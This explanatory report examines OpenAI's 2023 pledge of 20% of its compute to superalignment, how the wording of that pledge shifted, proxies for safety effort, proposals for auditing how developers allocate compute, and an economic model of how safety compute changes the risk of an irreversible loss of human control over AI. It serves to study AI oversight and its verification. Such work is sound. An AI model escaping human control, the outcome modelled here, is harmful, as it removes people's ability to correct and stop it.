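In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised the effort a fifth of the company's compute at the time. People close to the team later told reporters that the team got far less and that executives refused its requests for more chips.

### The announcement of July 2023

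OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice, in different words. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI introduces the team and says the company is dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later it pledges "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", this time for work on the problem of superintelligence alignment. OpenAI calls the new team its main research bet but expects many teams to contribute.

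"This effort" most naturally means the new team's work, but in the later passage OpenAI promises compute for a problem that any team could work on. Neither passage defines which projects count. However, OpenAI describes the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. A reader in 2023 therefore had good reason to think that work on ChatGPT's safety would not count towards the 20%.

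It is also unclear what total the 20% refers to. "Secured to date" seems to fix it at the July 2023 amount, but a company can secure chips by ordering them years before delivery. The Decoder described the pledge as 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could include future deliveries. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

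### What people close to the team reported

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers can request "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. The sources said executives routinely refused the team's flex requests. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

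The team still published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources' consistent accounts are good evidence for what they could observe directly. People who work with a team can know whether executives refused its requests and whether its budget was far below what the company had promised. The sources also took a risk by talking. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back former employees' vested equity if they criticised the company, although Altman said it had never done so.

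The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start. If so, Sutskever's loss of influence can't fully explain the shortage. The disagreement also makes it less likely that the sources coordinated their accounts.

Their testimony is weaker evidence of an exact share, because calculating one requires knowing OpenAI's total compute. Half a dozen people around a team of about 25 had probably discussed the refusals with one another, so their accounts are not fully independent. Staff who were satisfied with their budgets had less reason to talk to a reporter.

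The refusals also don't show how OpenAI ranked safety against other work. If executives refused other teams' flex requests just as often, the cause may have been a general shortage of chips. Kahn's report doesn't compare the team with others, and the sources' accounts don't show how much compute other teams used for related safety research.

After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. He co-led the team, so he was well placed to know. But in posts that The Blaze quotes, he also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, so his account comes from one side of a dispute.

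### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On 22 July 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman and asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked OpenAI to state the percentage it was actually dedicating only if the answer was no.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied by letter on 31 July. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), the company said it would uphold its 20% compute pledge for safety-related research over multiple years. It maintained that it had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team.

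Altman repeated the broader version the next day in a post that NDTV reproduces, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20%" of its computing resources to safety across the company. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* quotes the post but misstates the figure as "up to 20%".

| Version | 20% of what | For what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, opening | Compute secured by July 2023 | "This effort" | Not stated |
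| Announcement, later passage | Compute secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | Not stated |
| OpenAI's reply, July 2024 | Computing resources it had secured | Safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety across the company | Not stated |

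The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's account, because in it OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But those teams were supposed to work on superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI had distinguished from making current products safe. Under the 2024 version, the company could count tests of ChatGPT for harmful answers, including tests it would have run without any pledge.

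The team's low share of compute doesn't prove that OpenAI as a whole devoted a low share to safety. Some safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake all along. If researchers elsewhere in the company were doing the same kind of work, their compute could count towards the pledge if OpenAI had made it to solving the problem, but not if OpenAI had made it to the team. OpenAI's answer to the senators included no figure showing how much of this work there was.

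### How much the wording matters

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

Let C be the compute that the chips secured by July 2023 could supply in a year, and suppose OpenAI's fleet triples each year. The fleet can then supply C in the first year, 3C in the second, 9C in the third and 27C in the fourth. If the team gets a fraction f of C in year n, its share of the fleet that year is:

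share of fleet = f ÷ 3^(n − 1)

The table compares these readings with a promise of 20% of the whole fleet as it grows.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the current fleet each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8C |
| 20% of C each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8C |
| 5% of C each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2C |
| 1% of C for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2C |

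OpenAI would provide 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under either of the last two. By the fourth year, its whole fleet could supply the 0.2C promised under either of those two in less than three days. If "secured" included chips on order, C would be larger, and the shares in the last three rows would rise in proportion.

Tripling is an assumption, but OpenAI's data-centre power capacity did roughly triple in both 2024 and 2025. Its computing power probably grew faster, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Faster growth would make the shares in the last three rows fall more quickly.

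The four-year period ends in July 2027. If the pledge allows OpenAI to provide most of the compute near the end, nobody can yet say that OpenAI has broken the literal pledge, even if every source's account is correct. But the team needed to know when the compute would arrive to plan its research in 2023. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, so a large allocation in 2027 would come too late to help it.

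### The later report of 1% to 2%

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in an April 2026 investigation of OpenAI that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

The investigation drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI. Amodei left well before OpenAI created the team, so his notes can't be the source of that figure. Tech Brew's summary doesn't attribute the percentage to any particular document or person. The New Yorker's sources may also overlap with Kahn's, so the two reports may not be independent.

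Both reports put the team's share far below 20%, but it is unclear what total the 1% to 2% is a share of. At the assumed growth rate, the fleet would have been about 2.5 times its July 2023 size when OpenAI dissolved the team. Two percent of that fleet would have equaled 5% of C, enough at that point to match the reading of the pledge as 5% a year. If the 1% to 2% is a share of C, the team fell short even under that reading.

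The age of the hardware matters too. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100 in computing power. Suppose half of a company's chips were A100s and half were H100s, and a team got 2% of the chips, all A100s. The team would have about 1% of the company's computing power.

A small share of a large company's compute can exceed what most academics have. If C corresponded to 50,000 H100-equivalents, a figure chosen only for illustration, 1% would be 500, or 20 for each member of a 25-person team. Most of the NLP researchers surveyed in 2021 had fewer than eight GPUs. The company's team could run many small experiments but might still be unable to test its methods on the company's largest models.

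### A pledge that outsiders could check

To make a pledge checkable, a company must say what total the percentage applies to. It could choose all GPU-hours used for research and development, converted into H100-equivalents so that old chips don't count as much as new ones. It must also state the period, because a four-year total lets the company postpone almost all of the promised compute, whereas a quarterly minimum would reveal a shortfall within months.

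The company also has to name the recipient and say what happens to the pledge if it reorganises. A pledge to a type of research can continue under new managers, whereas one made to a team may end when the team does. The company has to define the type of research, including a rule for training runs that serve both safety and capability. Someone outside its management has to check the records and publish the result.

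OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20% of a total that outsiders didn't know, over a period that allowed delay, and it left two possible recipients. It didn't define which work counted or provide for an outside verifier. OpenAI could instead have promised at least 5% of its research and development GPU-hours each quarter to projects mainly about aligning models smarter than people, with a named auditor to report the percentage. The percentage would have been smaller, but outsiders could have known by the end of 2023 whether OpenAI was delivering it.

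Under a strict quarterly minimum, a team without a promising experiment might run wasteful jobs to reach the target. The company could reduce that risk by letting the team carry unused hours into the next quarter. It would then need to report both the hours it offered and the hours the team used, so that readers could tell whether the team left hours unused or was refused them.

OpenAI's later statements don't show how much of the 20% it has delivered. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, which discusses the company's September 2026 pause, doesn't state what share of compute it has devoted to safety.

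### Counting safety staff

When developers don't publish the share of compute they devote to safety, observers sometimes count safety staff instead. A Bloomberg Opinion column published by Mint in March 2026 reported a count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, based on LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. The firm identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

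The companies had declined to provide their own numbers, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still gave none when they objected that the estimates were too low. Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic was 119, which Anthropic said "materially understates" how many of its employees work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't respond.

Glass.ai could have counted too few or too many safety workers. It looked for them among people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", but a public profile may not mention safety work. It also considered fellows on temporary contracts and people who report bugs for rewards, some of whom may not be employees. The count is a useful rough estimate of visible safety staff, and the companies could easily improve on it by publishing their own figures and definitions.

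The result also depends on what counts as safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person) and that only about 16 remained. Glass.ai used a much wider definition that included security and protecting users' mental health.

Reorganisations can change a headcount even if everyone keeps doing the same work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams. A count by team name would show a loss of seven people, although all of them still worked at OpenAI.

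Even an exact staff count wouldn't show how much compute those people use. Let s be the share of staff who work on safety, and r the compute used per safety worker divided by the compute used per other employee. Then:

safety share of compute = sr ÷ (sr + 1 − s)

With 3.4% of staff in safety, the result could vary widely:

| Compute per safety worker, compared with other staff | Safety share of compute |
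|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 0.9% |
| The same | 3.4% |
| Twice as much | 6.6% |
| Five times as much | 15% |

These ratios are hypothetical, and the real one is hard to guess. Many other employees are lawyers, salespeople or recruiters who use little compute, which could raise the ratio. A small team training a frontier model may use tens of thousands of chips, which would lower it. AI agents make the ratio even harder to predict, because one researcher can direct many of them.

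The Bloomberg columnist notes that roughly a dozen of DeepMind's approximately 4,000 employees did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding. They made up about 0.3% of the workforce, but we can't infer from that share how much compute their experiments used.

### Counting published research

Papers and blog posts are another proxy. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. He gave their titles to a language model, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, and calculated how the safety share had changed over time.

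The safety share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke noted that Anthropic's share may have fallen because its capability teams began to publish more. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, an average of about six a year, so reclassifying one post could change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points.

When Finke posted his results on a forum, readers raised further problems. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment website, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a new version. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to large language models, which lowers its safety share.

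The most serious objection was that developers rarely publish research that improves their best models. Suppose a company completes 100 safety projects and publishes 80 of them, and completes 900 capability projects and publishes 90. Safety would make up 47% of its publications but only 10% of its projects.

Secrecy can also create a false trend. If the company had previously published 20% of its capability projects, safety would have made up 31% of its publications, and the rise to 47% would come entirely from greater secrecy about capability research. A company that restricts safety publications could produce the opposite error. Finke reports that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind find it harder to get resources or permission to publish, though he doesn't say how many told him this.

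Even if companies published everything, a count of papers would not show how much each experiment cost. One paper could come from an $18,000 study with small models, like the one by Wen and colleagues, or from a $4.4 million comparison of two large models trained from scratch.

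## How a developer's compute shares could be audited

A developer's own records could show how many GPU-hours it gives to safety, if they stated what each job was for and someone outside the company checked them. Larsen and Dean set out a detailed plan for this in November 2026. They mainly want to verify limits on the compute that goes into stronger models, but the same records would also help outsiders calculate the share that goes to safety.

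### From job logs to published shares

The company first logs every workload, meaning every job or stream of requests that uses its chips. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The entry for a research job also lists its code and data, the AI agent that started it, if any, and any other jobs or agents the job started. For requests to a model, the log records which model answered, the number of tokens and whether the exchange later feeds into training. An entry for monitoring identifies the work being monitored.

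The company then converts all its chips to one unit. Suppose it uses 10,000 hours on Google's TPUv7 chips for capability research and 10,000 hours on Amazon's Trainium2 chips for safety research. Safety gets half of the chip-hours but only 23% of the computing power, because a TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s and a Trainium2 as about 0.67. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

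Next, staff and AI classifiers sort the workloads into capability work and everything else. Capability work includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and any internal use of models for these purposes. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes chips that are spare or broken and new racks that aren't running yet. An auditor can add the logged and idle hours and compare the total with the hours the whole fleet could supply. A gap means the log is incomplete or the idle estimate is wrong.

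For Larsen and Dean's invented company, the full disclosure is:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2% of customer use that feeds into training brings the company's capability total to 66%. In a second invented example, a company that has slowed its research uses 20% of its compute for capability work and 51% for serving customers.

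The company would publish its shares every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a fraction q of the compute in that category is mislabelled, then:

chance that the sample includes a mislabelled project = 1 − (1 − q)³⁰

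A sample of 30 projects has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, but only a 45% chance if a fiftieth is. Sampling 30 projects every two weeks covers 780 a year, so even the smaller problem would almost certainly appear in a sample eventually. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the project's description, and sampling can't detect work missing from the log.

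Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as including deep, secure access to non-public information. An auditor who saw only the published percentages could check whether they add up, but not whether the developer had correctly classified the compute behind them.

Executives, or staff acting without their knowledge, could still misreport the shares. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish them in documents where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect legal exposure to make chief executives and boards check their figures more carefully.

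### What developers already record

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates the feasibility of measuring how companies distribute their compute as moderate to high. Companies probably track compute closely to control costs, and a large pre-training run needs months of planning and reserved hardware. According to the paper, the main difficulty is categorizing uses.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives a less hopeful assessment. It states that developers don't yet keep the records an audit would need, and that Anthropic's figure of 6% is based on best-effort labels for one week. The two assessments are compatible, because a billing system can record who used which chips and for how long without recording whether the work was meant to make models stronger.

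An audit also needs a rule for chips that the developer doesn't control. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to move this capacity to research. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue, whereas before 2026 OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the compute.

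Suppose two developers each control 100 units of compute and use 4 for safety, while cloud partners use another 20 units to host each developer's models. If one developer counts the partners' chips and the other doesn't, the first reports a safety share of 3.3% and the second reports 4%. Measuring safety as a share of research and development compute avoids this problem, because the partners' chips serve customers and are left out of the total.

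### Two classification rules applied to four cases

Anthropic counts evenly mixed work as capability work, whereas Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. But elsewhere they allow safety work to have "minimal" capability effects, so an auditor would still have to decide how much is minimal.

An interpretability study might look for signs of deception inside a model and also suggest a cheaper training method. Under Anthropic's rule, the study is safety work if safety was its main aim, but under Larsen and Dean's it is capability work unless the improvement in training is negligible.

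OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow human preferences. Larsen and Dean would count this kind of training as capability work. Under Anthropic's rule, the classification depends on whether the company judges safety to be the main aim.

A dangerous-capability test, such as an attempt to break into a simulated network, is safety work under Anthropic's rule. Larsen and Dean would not count it as capability work if the company used the results only to decide whether a release was safe, but they would if the company also used them to make its next model better at hacking.

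Training a misuse classifier is the easiest case. A small network that recognises requests for nerve agents does little to strengthen the main model, so both rules should exclude it from the capability total. Larsen and Dean list the compute for running such classifiers separately from research.

The table applies both rules to a hypothetical company with 100 units of research and development compute. In this example, the interpretability study led to an improvement in training, and the company used the dangerous-capability tests only for release decisions.

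| Work | Units used | Safety units, Anthropic's rule | Safety units, Larsen and Dean's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Training on human preferences | 8 | 0 if the aims are equal, 8 if safety is the main aim | 0 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training a misuse classifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other capability research | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety share | | 6% or 14% | 3% |

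The same work gives a safety share of 3%, 6% or 14%, depending on the rule used to classify it. The result under Anthropic's rule depends heavily on how someone judges the aims of one large training project. Larsen and Dean's rule depends less on intentions, but it doesn't count safety research that turns out to have other uses. It also doesn't define safety. Research on a more convenient chat window, for example, could fall outside capability work without making anyone safer, so an auditor would need to remove such projects before treating the non-capability total as a safety share.

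Westover and Sheffield want a definition that reasonable experts would apply consistently, even when companies have an incentive to redescribe their work. They note that counting everything a company does as capability work would meet that standard. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety, and because giving outside customers access spreads power and information about what the models can do. If auditors found the narrower definition too hard to apply, the exemptions for safety work and product development could be dropped.

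### An error as large as the safety share

Larsen and Dean think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a limit would have strong incentives to misreport. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% despite those incentives.

How much the 6% error affects a safety share depends on whether it is a percentage of all compute or only of capability compute. If it is 6% of all compute, the 66% capability total in the first example could be anywhere from 60% to 72%, and the 4% for other research could be anywhere from zero to 10%. If it is 6% of capability compute, the error is about 4 percentage points, as large as the whole category for other research. Either way, a company could report 4% for other research and do almost none.

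The error would be small only if it applied to each category separately, which would put other research between 3.8% and 4.2%. That precision would be hard to achieve, because mislabelling a small part of the capability work can double a small category. Anthropic's safety share is similarly small, at about 3% to 4% when converted to a share of all compute.

The 6% is an estimate for companies trying to mislead the auditor, so honest records might be much more accurate. Repeated disclosures would also help, because if a company makes similar labelling mistakes every fortnight, a rise from 4% to 8% probably reflects a real change even though neither figure is exact. But a new target could change how the company labels its work, which would make the trend as unreliable as the individual figures.

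### Why a limit is easier to check than a floor

A limit sets the most compute a company may use for capability work, while a floor sets the least it must use for safety. Suppose the law limits capability work to 20% of all compute and the audit can be off by 6 percentage points. A company that reports 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below the 66% in the example without a slowdown. With a safety floor of 5% and the same error, a company that does no safety research could appear to comply.

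Large jobs also make a limit easier to audit. On the Shanghai AI Laboratory cluster where evaluations made up almost 93% of the jobs, pretraining used 94% of the GPU time, so an auditor could have accounted for that time by examining about 7% of the jobs. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little compute as negligible for the same reason. But an auditor checking a safety floor couldn't ignore small jobs, because many safety experiments are small.

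The Effective Altruism Forum essay *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for internal research and development. An auditor would then need to separate research from serving customers, but not safety research from capability research. The drawback is that safety research would compete with capability research for compute under the cap.

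*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. Auditors with extensive internal access would check that this work really was for customers. The companies would also agree not to train on customers' data.

The same proposal includes a safety floor, a minimum share of compute for safety research. The group thinks a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because the company knows more about the work and most research will mix the two. It would therefore have auditors check whether the company had published the results and code. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors through publication.

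The floor would start at about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and could later rise to 25%. Companies could withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, but auditors would see the full records. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies might keep their best code and methods out of the safety experiments to protect their secrets, which would make the results less relevant to their real models.

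Publication wouldn't stop safety research from making models stronger. In its forecasts, the group assumes that allocating 25% of compute to safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research directly. On that assumption, safety compute would contribute to capabilities even if the auditor had labelled everything correctly.

### Verification through hardware

Earlier proposals focused on proving what chips had done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes receipts, which are verifiable records of individual workloads. An operator could combine receipts to show what its chips had not done, a method the paper calls "compute accounting".

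For example, 10,000 H100s can supply 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If receipts cover 7 million of them, 200,000 hours remain unexplained. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, those hours could provide at most 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The operator could therefore show that it hadn't used these chips that month to secretly train a model requiring 10²⁵ operations. The unexplained hours are 2.8% of the total, but that is close to Anthropic's estimated safety share of all compute.

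Receipts could also show that a monitoring system had checked a model in use, which would help verify monitoring compute. They are less useful for telling safety research from capability research, because two identical training jobs can have different purposes. Receipts could support the logs and the idle estimate in Larsen and Dean's plan, but people would still have to classify the research.

The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors would be enough for rules within the United States. Software could add assurance through zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. For an agreement between countries, the group wants stronger hardware checks, such as devices that monitor traffic between chips, because a government has more ways to interfere than a company does.

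A more drastic plan would build the limit into the chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an October 2026 paper he wrote with more than two dozen researchers. They propose that, for perhaps ten years, manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and produce inference-only chips instead. Because the new chips would be impractical for training new models, nobody would need to classify the jobs run on them. But safety researchers who need to retrain a large model couldn't use them either.

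### What an accurate share leaves out

An auditor could measure every share correctly and still miss how quickly a company's models are improving. Suppose a company triples its fleet while cutting capability work from 66% of its compute to 20%. For every 100 units of compute in the original fleet, capability work used 66 and now uses 60, a drop of only about 9% even though its share fell by more than two-thirds.

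Better methods can also replace compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a comment by a METR employee writing in a personal capacity. The employee says that more efficient use of compute seems to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, with lower values meaning better predictions, and the employee therefore thinks it would be a better guide to pace than compute alone.

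OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could share, and reports that its logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. But thezvi points out that the measure covers only pre-training, and that scores depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens. Perplexity also doesn't show how much compute went to safety, so it could supplement an audit of compute shares but not replace one.

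## Models of how much compute safety should get

Proposals for safety's share range from 5% of a developer's compute to a third of its research budget, and these numbers were mostly chosen by judgement. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has instead modelled what extra safety compute would cost and who should give it up.

### Proposed minimum shares

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The proposal is for a share of spending rather than compute, and it includes work such as risk assessment and reducing bias.

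Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for the one-third figure: the stakes are high, and safety funding should be comparable to capability funding. They don't derive the figure from either reason. If a budget contained only safety and capability research, equal funding would mean half. They also cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, which supports an increase but not any particular share.

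The AI Futures Project's minimums of 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research would leave 5% of compute for capability research. The customer minimum lets companies keep earning revenue while they do less research. The group offers its figures as examples, not calculations, apart from the cautious 5% starting point for safety.

Larsen and Dean's plan illustrates a slowdown with a hypothetical company, which goes from spending 4% of its compute on research other than capability work, including safety, to 11%. They roughly estimate that limiting capability work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes shifting compute and talent to serving customers, developing new applications and making further automation safer, but only after automated AI research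 crosses a risk threshold.

### Three uses of compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026), Gan divides a developer's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period lasts 18 months in the reference case.

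Capability advances at this pace:

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

| Symbol | Meaning | Reference case |
|---|---|---|
| F | Capability | 0 at the start, 1 at the endpoint |
| φ(F) | Productivity of research that uses a model of capability F | Ten times as high at the endpoint as at the start |
| K | The developer's total compute, relative to the start | Doubles every six months |
| x | Share of compute for capability research | 50% |
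| ε | How strongly the pace responds to research compute | 1/2 |

Safety research gets a share s (5% in the reference case) and customers get a share i (45%). The three shares always add up to 100%. When ε is 1/2, a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. Because compute doubles every six months, its effect on the pace doubles every 12 months.

### Moving ten points to safety

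Suppose the developer moves ten percentage points from capability research to safety. Capability research falls from 50% to 40%, and safety triples from 5% to 15%. At any given date and capability level, the new pace relative to the old one is:

√(40 ÷ 50) = 0.894

Research therefore runs at about 89% of its former pace. To find the new endpoint, we can compare the research effort that each version of the developer has accumulated. Both pass through the same capability levels, so φ(F) cancels out. In units where the reference developer's accumulated effort after t months is 2^(t/12) − 1, it needs:

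2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83

The slower developer reaches the same total when:

0.894 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83

t = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ 0.894) ≈ 19.3 months

The endpoint arrives about 1.3 months late. Without growth in compute, it would arrive after 18 ÷ 0.894 = 20.1 months, or 2.1 months late. Growth shortens the delay because the slower developer does its later research with more chips.

The same calculation shows what the proposed minimums would do to this developer:

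| Change | Capability share | Relative pace | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 50% | 100% | 18 months |
| Ten points moved to safety | 40% | 89% | 19.3 months |
| A third of research compute for safety | 36.7% | 86% | 19.8 months |
| AI Futures Project's minimums, with spillover | 10% | 45% | 28.2 months |
| The same minimums, without spillover | 5% | 32% | 33.1 months |

The third row applies the proposed one-third share to compute instead of money and keeps the customers' share unchanged. The fourth adds the 5% of compute that the AI Futures Project uses in its forecasts to represent spillover from safety research. The group has its own forecasting model, so these dates are only what Gan's formula implies.

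### From safety compute to risk

Gan models one kind of catastrophe, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance per month that it happens, if it hasn't already:

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

The term h is the monthly risk from operating models at the current capability level, and k is the risk from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both. When S rises by 0.69, the hazard halves.

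Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous level, but people also spend longer exposed to the models that already exist. If H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is:

probability = 1 − e^(−H)

The rate at which the developer gains safety knowledge, relative to the reference case, is:

learning rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 5%)

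In the reference case, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since researchers can learn by studying models already in use. The other half depends on safety compute, with diminishing returns. Tripling the share of compute used for safety raises the overall rate of learning by 37%. Doubling the rate takes nine times as much safety compute, or 45% of the developer's total.

In the reference case, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If the ten points in the worked example come from capability research, Gan's formulas give a probability of about 53%. If the points come from customers' compute instead, the probability is about 57%, because capability advances on schedule and safety researchers have less time.

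### Who should give up the compute

The extra delay also hurts customers, who get better models later and may have to wait for more compute. Gan assumes that capability research is no longer needed at the endpoint, which frees half of the developer's chips. If customers can use all of those chips at once, their share of the developer's chips rises from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot with each month of delay. If they can't use any of them, their share stays at 45% and they lose much less.

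To compare the two sources, Gan limits how much service customers may lose. The main limit is 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The value of service depends on the model's quality and the square root of the compute, so doubling customers' compute raises the value of a given model's service by 41%. Under the main limit, a constant 14.8% of compute can go from customers to safety, which leaves customers with 35.2%.

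The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point to safety from there. Services are in the model's own units.

| | From customers | From capability research, if customers can use the freed chips | From capability research, if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in total hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Services lost | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Hazard reduction per unit of services | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

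If customers can use the freed chips, they should fund the extra safety compute. Otherwise capability research should contribute as well. The two sources are equally good when reaching the endpoint would raise the value of customers' services by 34%. Because value depends on the square root of compute, the corresponding customer share is:

35.2% × 1.343² ≈ 63.5%

Taking compute for safety from capability research therefore sacrifices less than taking it from customers if customers could use less than 63.5% of compute after the endpoint, and the reverse is true above that share.

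The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. In the table, a threshold above 95% means that capability research is the cheaper source of compute even if customers can use all the freed chips, and a threshold below 45% means that customers are the cheaper source even if they can use none of them.

| Assumption changed | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on how much customers can use |
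| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Pace responds weakly to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Pace rises in proportion to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% | Capability research |
| Service value follows the fourth root of compute and quality | 239.9% | Capability research |
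| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Capability research |

The last row reflects the growing cost of taking compute from customers who have little left. The threshold depends little on the length of the takeoff period, ranging from about 61% to 64% for periods of 9 to 36 months.

### How one company's accounts change the answer

Losing one percentage point of compute slows capability research less when its share is larger. The loss delays the endpoint by 0.11 months at a 50% share and by 0.09 months at 65%. Gan finds that once the share exceeds 64%, it is better to take compute for safety from capability research than from customers, however much compute customers can use.

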